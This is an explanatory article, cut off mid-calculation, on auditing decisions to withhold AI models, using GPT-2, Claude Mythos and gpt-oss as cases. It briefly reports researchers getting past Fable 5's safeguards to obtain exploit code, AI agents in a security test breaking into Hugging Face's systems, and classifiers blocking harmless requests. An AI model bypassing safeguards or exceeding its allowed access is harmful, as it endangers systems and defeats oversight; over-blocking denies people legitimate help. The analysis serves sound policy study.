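# Retrospective audits of decisions to withhold AI models

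## Forms of withholding, and what a later audit has to establish

A developer withholds an AI model when it keeps the finished model, or one of its capabilities, from the general public because it fears that some users would do harm with it. Withholding can last a few weeks or have no end date. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not publish in full until that November. The most prominent recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations, mainly because of its skill at breaking into software.

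A retrospective audit is a structured review of whether a decision to withhold a model was warranted. Without one, outsiders have to guess how much of a developer's caution to believe. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the Mythos announcement with the GPT-2 one and concluded that Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Both could be true, and readers can learn little from an announcement about how much there is of each.

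### The forms

The simplest way to withhold a model is not to release it at all. In May 2019, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, released a conversational demo built on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large version of the model, according to the timeline OpenAI published that summer.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many, with time between steps to watch for harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). Definitions of the practice differ. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the purpose is to give people time to assess the models, discuss them and evaluate the effects of each stage. Under the definition in Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design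 an AI ethics board* (2023), the developer releases the larger model only if it has observed no meaningful misuse of the smaller one. A developer that waits three months without looking for misuse meets the first definition but not the second, so an auditor has to find out which one the developer had in mind.

Under restricted access, only selected users can run the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to deploy models of its class widely once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. When selected defenders get a model before the public, as they did here, the interval is a defender-first window.

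A developer can also sell a model to everyone and withhold one capability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but it has classifiers. These are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers also catch harmless requests.

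In the last form of withholding, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI filtered out some text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards before it trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. This is a borderline case of withholding because the developer has no finished capability to keep back. It is also hard to audit, because there is nothing to compare the filtered model with unless someone trains an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. ITPro reported that Anthropic did related work on Claude Opus 4.7, experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" its hacking skills.

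### Hosted access and open weights

The forms above differ in who gets what. Whether the developer can later change its mind depends on a separate distinction, between releasing a model's weights and offering hosted access. Weights are the model's learned parameters, stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the files stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests and get answers. The developer can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, tighten a filter or shut off access entirely.

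In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government's approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

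Nobody can recall open weights, meaning weights that anyone can download. The developer does not know who holds copies, and deleting the original does not affect them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, therefore applies a one-time penalty to open release for losses that persist because the weights cannot be recalled. This is in addition to the ongoing losses from ordinary misuse.

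Withdrawing a hosted model stops only future use. A user who has already obtained a working attack program keeps it, and anyone who steals the weights has them as permanently as if the developer had published them. People who can download a model may still be unable to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

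How much caution a developer could justify depends partly on whether it was withholding weights or hosted access. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but one that has published them cannot take them back, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. This reason is much weaker for hosted access because the developer can close the service, although closing it would not undo any damage already done. Comparisons between GPT-2 and Mythos tend to overlook this difference. OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2's weights permanently, while Anthropic was deciding whether to open a service that it could have closed again.

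No form of release is best under all assumptions, so an auditor cannot approve or condemn a decision from its form alone. Commey compared four policies (controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions) across 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse a public release invites. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey stresses that these figures are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the assumptions. Widening the assumed ranges raised the figure for controlled access to 32.3%.

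### The main cases

Four cases recur in the argument over withholding.

| Case | What the developer held back | Period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The full model, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | 14 February to 5 November 2019 (264 days) | OpenAI published the full weights |
| Biological safeguards (Anthropic) | Answers to a narrow set of requests related to bioweapons | From May 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic widened the block in June 2026 to most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 |
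| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | An open-weight model, pending further safety tests | July to August 2025 | OpenAI published the weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | The whole model, mainly for fear of cyberattacks | Announced 7 April 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, on 9 June 2026 |

GPT-2's dates are clear enough. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened. For Mythos, the length of the delay depends on which start date is used. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the time between the restricted announcement and the public release at less than three months; the exact figure is 63 days. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according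 to its *System Card* (2026), and the wait from that date was 105 days. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also counts from February when he cites the delay as a sacrifice made for safety.

The Mythos case may not have ended either. The public got a model of the same class, but with the feared capability blocked. In October 2026 Anthropic still reserved its strongest hacking capabilities for security professionals who qualify through a verification programme, which now has three tiers.

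The gpt-oss case has the opposite problem. Commey's release records correctly list the model's weights as released on the day it was announced, so the recorded wait is zero. But OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. Records that start at the announcement leave out any earlier delay.

Some decisions to withhold a model never become public. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Whatever their reasons, most of these groups left no public record of their decisions for an auditor to examine. The well-known cases are the ones that developers chose to announce, so they may not be typical.

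### False alarms and misses

A developer can err by withholding a model that would have done little harm (a false alarm) or by releasing one that does serious harm (a miss). A miss tends to leave evidence, such as victims and server logs, but no one reports the research that wasn't done or the software flaws that weren't fixed because of a false alarm. If no attacks follow a decision to withhold a model, an auditor also can't tell from that alone whether the restriction prevented them or there were none to prevent.

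Reducing one error usually increases the other. The same trade-off applies to Anthropic's filters, which act on single requests. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When it later trained a new classifier to stop one technique for bypassing its safeguards, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more routine coding work.

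The June suspension, which was the government's decision rather than the developer's, may itself have been a false alarm. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This suggests that the suspension kept little from attackers that they did not already have. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose products the order had shut down, which illustrates why someone other than the developer should do the checking.

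### How an audit differs from an evaluation or an investigation

A pre-release evaluation assesses the model before the decision is made and produces a forecast. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. It then tested the model's skills in hacking, biology and other fields, and had outside groups, including government organisations, run their own tests. Anthropic judged in the system card, for example, that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. An auditor can later assess how accurate that forecast was.

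An incident investigation starts from harm that has occurred and works back to its cause. In July 2026, AI agents from an internal OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and OpenAI found in its own inquiry that an unreleased research model was the main driver. These accounts explain the break-in but, as Commey points out, they do not establish that ordinary hosted access caused it or that publishing weights would have prevented it.

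A retrospective audit starts from the decision, often with no incident to explain. The auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had decided otherwise. Evaluations and investigations provide part of the evidence for that comparison.

### The questions

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the digital-rights group EFF criticised how OpenAI had carried out the decision but left open whether it was correct. EFF was right to separate the two, and an auditor needs to go further, because asking whether the decision was warranted involves at least five questions.

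1. Was the feared capability real? Outsiders could check little of this when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since 99% of the flaws it had found were still open to attack and publishing them would have helped attackers. For many of them Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that it had the details at the time.

2. Would attackers have lacked it otherwise? What counts is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The answer varies by attacker. A state agency may be able to steal weights or use a comparable foreign model (a substitute), while a casual criminal may depend on whatever is public and easy to use.

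3. Did the delay achieve anything? Time protects nobody by itself. For a defender-first window to give defenders a head start, in Commey's formulation, they must have protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release.

4. What did it cost? Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Other people pay too, including defenders whom the restriction shuts out.

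5. Was the decision reasonable on the evidence then available? OpenAI wrote in February 2019 that it was not sure it had made the right choice. Anthropic's system card notes that the company's own scaling policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The auditor therefore cannot simply check the decision against that policy, and has to reconstruct the reasons.

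An audit can reach different answers on whether the capability was real, whether the restriction kept it from attackers, and whether defenders benefited from early access. If the capability was real but the most important attackers already had a substitute, the restriction mostly delayed everyone else. If the capability was weaker than it first appeared, the decision was a false alarm, though it may still have been sensible. If defenders had early access and fixed nothing, the fault may lie with how they used the time.

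They also change while the restriction lasts. By the time OpenAI published the full GPT-2, other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Constantin reported that by October 2026 Anthropic itself was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A restriction that made sense when it began can stop making sense later, so the auditor has to ask the second question again for each month the developer kept it.

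## Judging the decision by what was known or by what happened

People who call a decision to withhold a model "justified" can mean three things. Under the evidence standard, the decision was justified if it was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time or could have found out with ordinary care. Under the outcome standard, it was justified if the danger was real and the delay prevented more harm than it caused. Under the rule standard, it was justified if the developer followed the rules it had published for itself.

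These standards can easily give different verdicts. Suppose a developer withholds a model because it writes working attack code in tests, then finds a month later that a subtle fault in the tests had inflated the scores. The decision was reasonable on the evidence available but turned out to be a false alarm, and if the developer's rules don't mention hacking, the rule standard doesn't apply. Another developer might release a model without the tests its own rules require and be lucky that it causes no harm.

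A commentator's verdict can change with the standard applied. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good decisions about what to release and when, "based on what is known at the time". But he expected both companies to rewrite or sidestep a risk threshold if a model crossed it in a way they thought harmless, and argued that they should honour such thresholds as written.

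The words "could have found out with ordinary care" matter because a developer may have been wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on traffic from the roughly 50,000 people who rated and tested its models through outside platforms. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its February assessment had left out those platforms. An auditor should likewise be able to find that a decision to withhold rested on a wrong assessment, even if no known harm followed.

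### An expected-cost test

To apply the evidence standard, an auditor needs some way to work out how much caution a given fear justifies. A simple test compares the harm that a delay can be expected to prevent with the cost of the delay. The developer should withhold the model if

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance that release causes serious harm, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that the delay prevents, and C is the cost of the delay. If p is 2%, H is $50 billion and r is 0.3, the delay is worth up to $300 million. Yet in 98 of 100 such cases nothing would have happened anyway.

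Suppose each delay costs $200 million, so 100 such decisions cost $20 billion. Two of the models would have caused $50 billion of harm each, and the delays prevent 30% of that, or $30 billion in total. The policy has a net benefit of $10 billion, but this would be hard to see in the individual cases. In 98 of them, the delay has no visible benefit. In the other two, if the delay reduces each disaster by 30%, the public still sees $35 billion of damage, so those decisions don't look like successes either.

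The result is sensitive to the inputs. If a delay costs $200 million, the break-even value of p is about 1.3%, so a developer that put the chance at 1% should have released the model. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. An auditor should therefore check whether the decision is justified across a plausible range of values, and whether the developer wrote down any estimate at all. The auditor should examine r as carefully as p. If attackers already have a good substitute, so that r is only 0.02, and the other inputs are unchanged, the developer is justified in spending no more than $20 million on delay.

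### Waiting before an irreversible step

The test above counts only the harm that delay prevents directly, but delay can also give an AI developer time to learn before it takes a step it cannot undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area whose future value was uncertain. The planner can develop a preserved area later but cannot reverse development. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should therefore adjust the expected benefits of developing now downward, even if it is indifferent to risk.

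The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings $1.5 billion in benefits and carries a 2% chance of $50 billion in harm. If the developer can only publish now or never, it should publish, for an expected gain of $500 million. But suppose it can instead wait three months, at a cost of $200 million, and learn for certain whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
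|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $1.5bn − 2% × $50bn | $0.50bn |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 98% × $1.5bn − $0.2bn | $1.27bn |
| Offer hosted access now and close it if harm appears | 98% × $1.5bn − 2% × $5bn | $1.37bn |

Waiting is worth $770 million more than publishing now, even though publishing now is worthwhile in itself. The last row assumes that closing a hosted service stops 90% of the harm and that a dangerous model brings no benefits. On those assumptions, the developer does slightly better by opening the service at once than by waiting. If closing the service stopped only half the harm, waiting would be better.

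Waiting helps only if the developer learns something. A developer that waits three months and learns nothing faces the same choice as before and has spent $200 million. An auditor should therefore ask what the developer set out to learn during the delay and whether the answer could have changed its plans.

### Marcus's argument from the absence of catastrophe

In June 2026, after Anthropic released Fable 5, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle". He was mainly criticizing the publicity, but his argument also bears on whether the restriction was needed. He said that two months after the Mythos announcement the world had not ended, and that Anthropic had suddenly stopped treating Mythos as too dangerous to release, "tacked some guardrails on" and put it on sale. He also said the same routine of "scare,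 hype, release" had happened before with GPT-2, whose 2019 announcement listed several people who later moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

Only selected users had Mythos Preview during those two months, so the fact that the world didn't end is weak evidence about the restriction. It doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had given everyone access.

Even if a withheld model had been released openly without disaster, we would have learned little about a small risk. Assuming releases are independent, rejecting a 2% chance of disaster per release at the usual 5% significance level would take about 150 releases in a row without one. Rejecting a 50% chance would take only five. The absence of catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against predictions of near-certain disaster, but hardly any evidence against a small chance of a very large one.

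Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar reply in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to another critic who had pointed to the lack of visible disasters. He offered other explanations: safeguards might be working, most break-ins might still be undetected, criminals might be slow to change their methods, or Mythos might be so far ahead of other models that attackers had nothing like it. He still put the chance that its hacking abilities had been overstated at 50%.

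Marcus's premise that Anthropic suddenly changed its mind is partly wrong. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Fable 5 is a version of a new model, according to the June system card (Anthropic, 2026). Releasing it with classifiers was roughly the plan Anthropic had announced in April.

If classifiers made a model of this class safe enough to sell in June, Anthropic might have been able to sell one with classifiers in April. Wiblin conceded that broad access with "trigger-happy guardrails" would probably have been fine, though he thought the guardrails might be the main reason. If he is right, comparing the restriction with an unprotected release overstates its benefit. It should be compared with a protected release, and r should include only the harm that withholding prevents beyond what the classifiers would have stopped. To settle this, an auditor would need to know when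 adequate classifiers were ready and how they performed in tests at the time.

The parallel with GPT-2 is weak evidence of salesmanship, because every honest staged release also begins with a warning and ends with a release. Stronger evidence would be that a developer never stated what had to change before release, or released the model without that change. Marcus also cites the rise in Anthropic's valuation after the announcement, but this is weak evidence too, since a company can profit from a correct warning.

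The parts of Marcus's argument that hold up are his doubt about whether a protected release was possible sooner and his complaint about exaggeration. Wiblin himself withdrew a line from his April video that described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

### Why successful precautions look needless

Marcus's first premise, that a precaution which works leaves no harm to see, raises an old difficulty, and the best-known example is the Y2K problem. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When 1 January 2000 passed with only scattered faults, some people credited the repairs and others decided that the threat had been a hoax. Both explanations fit that outcome, so it could not show which was right.

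Comparisons between countries were more informative. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared little also had no serious trouble, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that late starters depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. This is plausible for some of the spending, but it also implies that the late starters did not need a large programme of their own.

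Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. An auditor can test what a withheld model is able to do, but cannot observe what criminals would have done with it if it had been released. The nearest equivalent to Quiggin's comparison is to look at similar models that other developers released with fewer restrictions.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Even an auditor who accepts the evidence standard will find it hard to apply after the event. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been. On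 average, the group that was not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%.

Hindsight bias persisted in an experiment where Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Telling an auditor to disregard what happened is therefore unlikely to be enough.

A related error is to judge a decision by its outcome even when everyone agrees on what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of this error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the doctor knew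 the same facts in both versions. Participants in the studies who were asked generally said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

Fischhoff's result concerns how people estimate p, while Baron and Hershey's concerns how they judge a decision once p is fixed. In a review of a withheld model, both errors bias reviewers in the same direction. Most precautions against unlikely disasters are followed by no disaster, so reviewers will tend to think the risk was always negligible and the developer was foolish to worry. After an attack, they will tend to think the danger was obvious. The experiments don't show how large these effects would be among professional auditors with a full file, but they are a good reason to have some reviewers judge the file without knowing the outcome.

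### Whether Anthropic kept to its own policy

The rule standard avoids much of this trouble because an auditor can check a decision against a written text. But Anthropic's scaling policy neither required nor forbade the restriction on Mythos. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, version 3.1, issued five days before the Mythos announcement, clarified that the company could pause development even when the policy didn't require it. A developer with that much freedom can hardly break its rules by being cautious. The dispute is about whether Anthropic disclosed the risks on time.

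Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It committed the company to publishing a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk assessment if it "publicly deploy[ed]" one significantly more capable than those it had already assessed. Anthropic also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that a model used inside the company could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to its staff on the day the policy took effect and published the discussion 42 days later, on 7 April.

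A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that this was probably too late under the public-deployment rule. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company had released the model to "a small set of external customers" before 7 April, and the company's launch announcement said that many partners had been using it for several weeks. If giving the model to selected organisations counted as public deployment, the discussion was due when the first of them got access.

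A commenter outside Anthropic replied that "public deployment" naturally means the general public can use the model, and the public could not. Others objected that Anthropic itself had cited the public-deployment rule to explain why it was publishing the discussion, and that it should not benefit from ambiguity in its own commitments.

The system card supports both sides. Anthropic cites the rule in it, but also notes, when explaining a change of heading, that "the model has not been released". If selected outside users count as the public, the discussion came weeks late; otherwise, the rule did not yet apply and Anthropic published early. The discussion was due on 7 April only if the 40 or so additional organisations counted as the public and the launch partners did not, which is hard to defend. Anthropic's own use of the rule makes the charge plausible, but a breach is not established because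 the policy did not define who counts as the public.

The charge under the 30-day rule is weaker. Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that amounts to a significant additional risk. The 30 days also ran from Anthropic's own determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it. As *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* acknowledges, the company would have been on time if it made the determination after 8 March. Only internal records could show whether and when it did so.

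In *joanv's shortform*, joanv asked for clarity about what looked like "a funny coincidence". Commenters noted that Anthropic had published its first Risk Report on 24 February, the same day it gave staff access to Mythos, and wondered whether the report should have covered the model. One pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to leave Mythos out, it could have waited a day before giving staff access. It is unclear whether the report or the staff access came first, but timestamps would settle it.

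Publishing late does not show that Anthropic was wrong to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. But an earlier discussion would have given an auditor a record of the company's thinking dated before the publicity began.

The rule standard has a more general weakness because the developer writes the rules and can change them. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit. Anthropic says its new policy extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests.

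The Mythos system card contains a more serious example. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the "significant help" it described. The company argued that this was not the danger it had meant and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May, and the threshold now refers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. An auditor has to apply the version in force on the day of the decision, even if the new wording describes the danger better, because otherwise a developer could pass the audit by changing the threshold afterwards.

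Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, narrows the kinds of risk that trigger the 30-day rule, but it leaves some of the timing unclear because it still does not define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination. It still commits the company to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year. With access to the right records, that reviewer could probably settle when the discussion was due. The review would not cover whether withholding Mythos was wise, because the policy directs it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

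## GPT-2's staged release and what an absence of observed misuse shows

GPT-2 has the longest record of any well-known decision to withhold a model. OpenAI documented each step of the release, outsiders copied the model before the release was complete, and almost eight years have passed in which the feared harm could have appeared. The caution may well have been needless, but the lack of observed misuse is one of the weaker reasons to think so, although critics tend to rely on it alone.

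### What OpenAI feared and what it kept back

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI reported that the model wrote realistic text about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

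OpenAI listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already write such material by hand, but the company worried that a model could produce it in bulk. On 14 February 2019 it published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

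OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that its release strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. An auditor should judge OpenAI by these fairly modest aims. Outsiders did copy the model, but OpenAI had predicted this, so copying alone doesn't show that the plan failed.

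### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

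In its earlier posts, OpenAI labelled the first three models 117M, 345M and 762M. Starting in May, the company also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI labs share their work, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes the staged release as a feedback loop between the lab and the outside world. The factors OpenAI said in May that it had considered included how easily each model size produced coherent text, how much work a human still had to do, how soon others might publish a copy, the demand for beneficial uses, and what experts could infer about uses that nobody could observe. OpenAI gave these factors no weights and set no thresholds. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan to release the full version within months, but it did not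 say how much misuse would change the plan.

OpenAI monitored public online forums for signs of misuse. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorts potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills and little money, people able to build a malicious product such as a scam, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. OpenAI found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people who did not seem to understand the technology well, and this discussion had declined by May. It found no working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that state-level groups are harder to monitor.

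### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But a person had selected these articles from the model's outputs, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% therefore reflects GPT-2 with a human editor, whereas OpenAI mainly feared text produced in such volume that nobody would edit it.

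To inform OpenAI's final release decision, Cornell researchers asked about 200 people per model to rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. If individual ratings typically varied by about two points, chance would often produce a gap of 0.2 between two groups of that size, so the study gives little evidence of a difference between the two largest models.

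The 774-million model released in August accounted for 0.65 points, or 77%, of the 0.84-point difference in credibility between the 355-million model and the full one. On this measure, OpenAI was withholding less than a quarter of the difference in the last months of the delay. Credibility is only part of what a spammer needs, though. A larger model might also produce usable text more often, which would matter more for bulk use, and the survey did not test that.

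Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller body of text) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for these ideologies. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group wanted to, or that the propaganda would persuade more people than what such groups already wrote themselves.

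OpenAI trained its own classifier to tell the full model's output from ordinary web text, and it detected about 95% of GPT-2's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then on a website where 1,000 of 100,000 posts were machine-written, it would flag 950 machine posts and 4,950 human ones. About five in six flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of text, about nine in ten would be right. OpenAI had said in August that a practical detector would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Websites therefore had no reliable way to count the GPT-2 posts they were hosting, which weakens any claim that there were none.

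### The copies

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a copy of GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed 80 processors. Renting them would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or perhaps twice as much with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

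Connor Leahy, a student, made an early attempt to replicate GPT-2 on his own and planned to publish the result. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the work, which was mostly a struggle with Google's cloud software. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) then conceded that his copy matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse. He still withheld it, largely as a gesture of cooperation, after people outside OpenAI argued with him about the precedent of releasing it.

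After OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and said that the students had no previous experience with language modelling. The copy scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they ran. They argued that the delay could protect people only if the model was hard to copy, that it was not hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They had also tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's creators about technical details.

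Because OpenAI had not released its training data, the students built a substitute from links that Reddit users had recommended, and they published that as well. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown project as evidence that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That would have taken about six months at the students' pace, and perhaps less with a professional team. The restriction therefore gave OpenAI sole control over public access to a full-strength version for roughly six months, rather than the full nine.

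### The argument at the time

Many researchers reacted with hostility. In tweets from the week of the announcement, collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model inflated its importance and let the company talk about saving the world. Others said GPT-2 was only a larger version of what already existed. Howard thought this missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step and GPT-2 astonished people outside the field.

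Howard set out the case for release, but on whether OpenAI should release the model he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought the most serious threat was a foreign government that could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign. He argued that withholding the model would barely slow such a government down, while denying the model to small organisations and people who might build defences. But he also compared an unannounced release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it, and he welcomed the few months of warning.

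Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of public support. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules, the fake ones were detectable because their wording was almost identical. A language model could write thousands of short comments that all differed. Zelikman accepted that governments and large companies could train their own models and that a public copy would probably appear within months, but he hoped lawmakers would use that time.

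Howard and Zelikman agreed on most of the facts, including that the delay would be short and would not stop a well-funded attacker. They disagreed about who would make better use of a few months, and neither had much evidence.

### How much the silence proves

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. It added that "we cannot be aware of all threats", and that motivated actors could reproduce a language model without waiting for a release.

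A critic might conclude from the absence of observed misuse that the caution was needless. That conclusion assumes that somebody would have noticed misuse, that observers watched for long enough, and that the feared harm depended on GPT-2 in particular.

The importance of noticing can be put in numbers. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that somebody will misuse the model to meaningful effect, and gives OpenAI and everyone else a 30% chance of noticing if it happens. The chance of misuse that nobody notices is 20% × 70%, or 14%. The chance of no misuse is 80%. If nobody reports any misuse, the observer should now believe that there was some with probability

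14% / (14% + 80%) ≈ 15%

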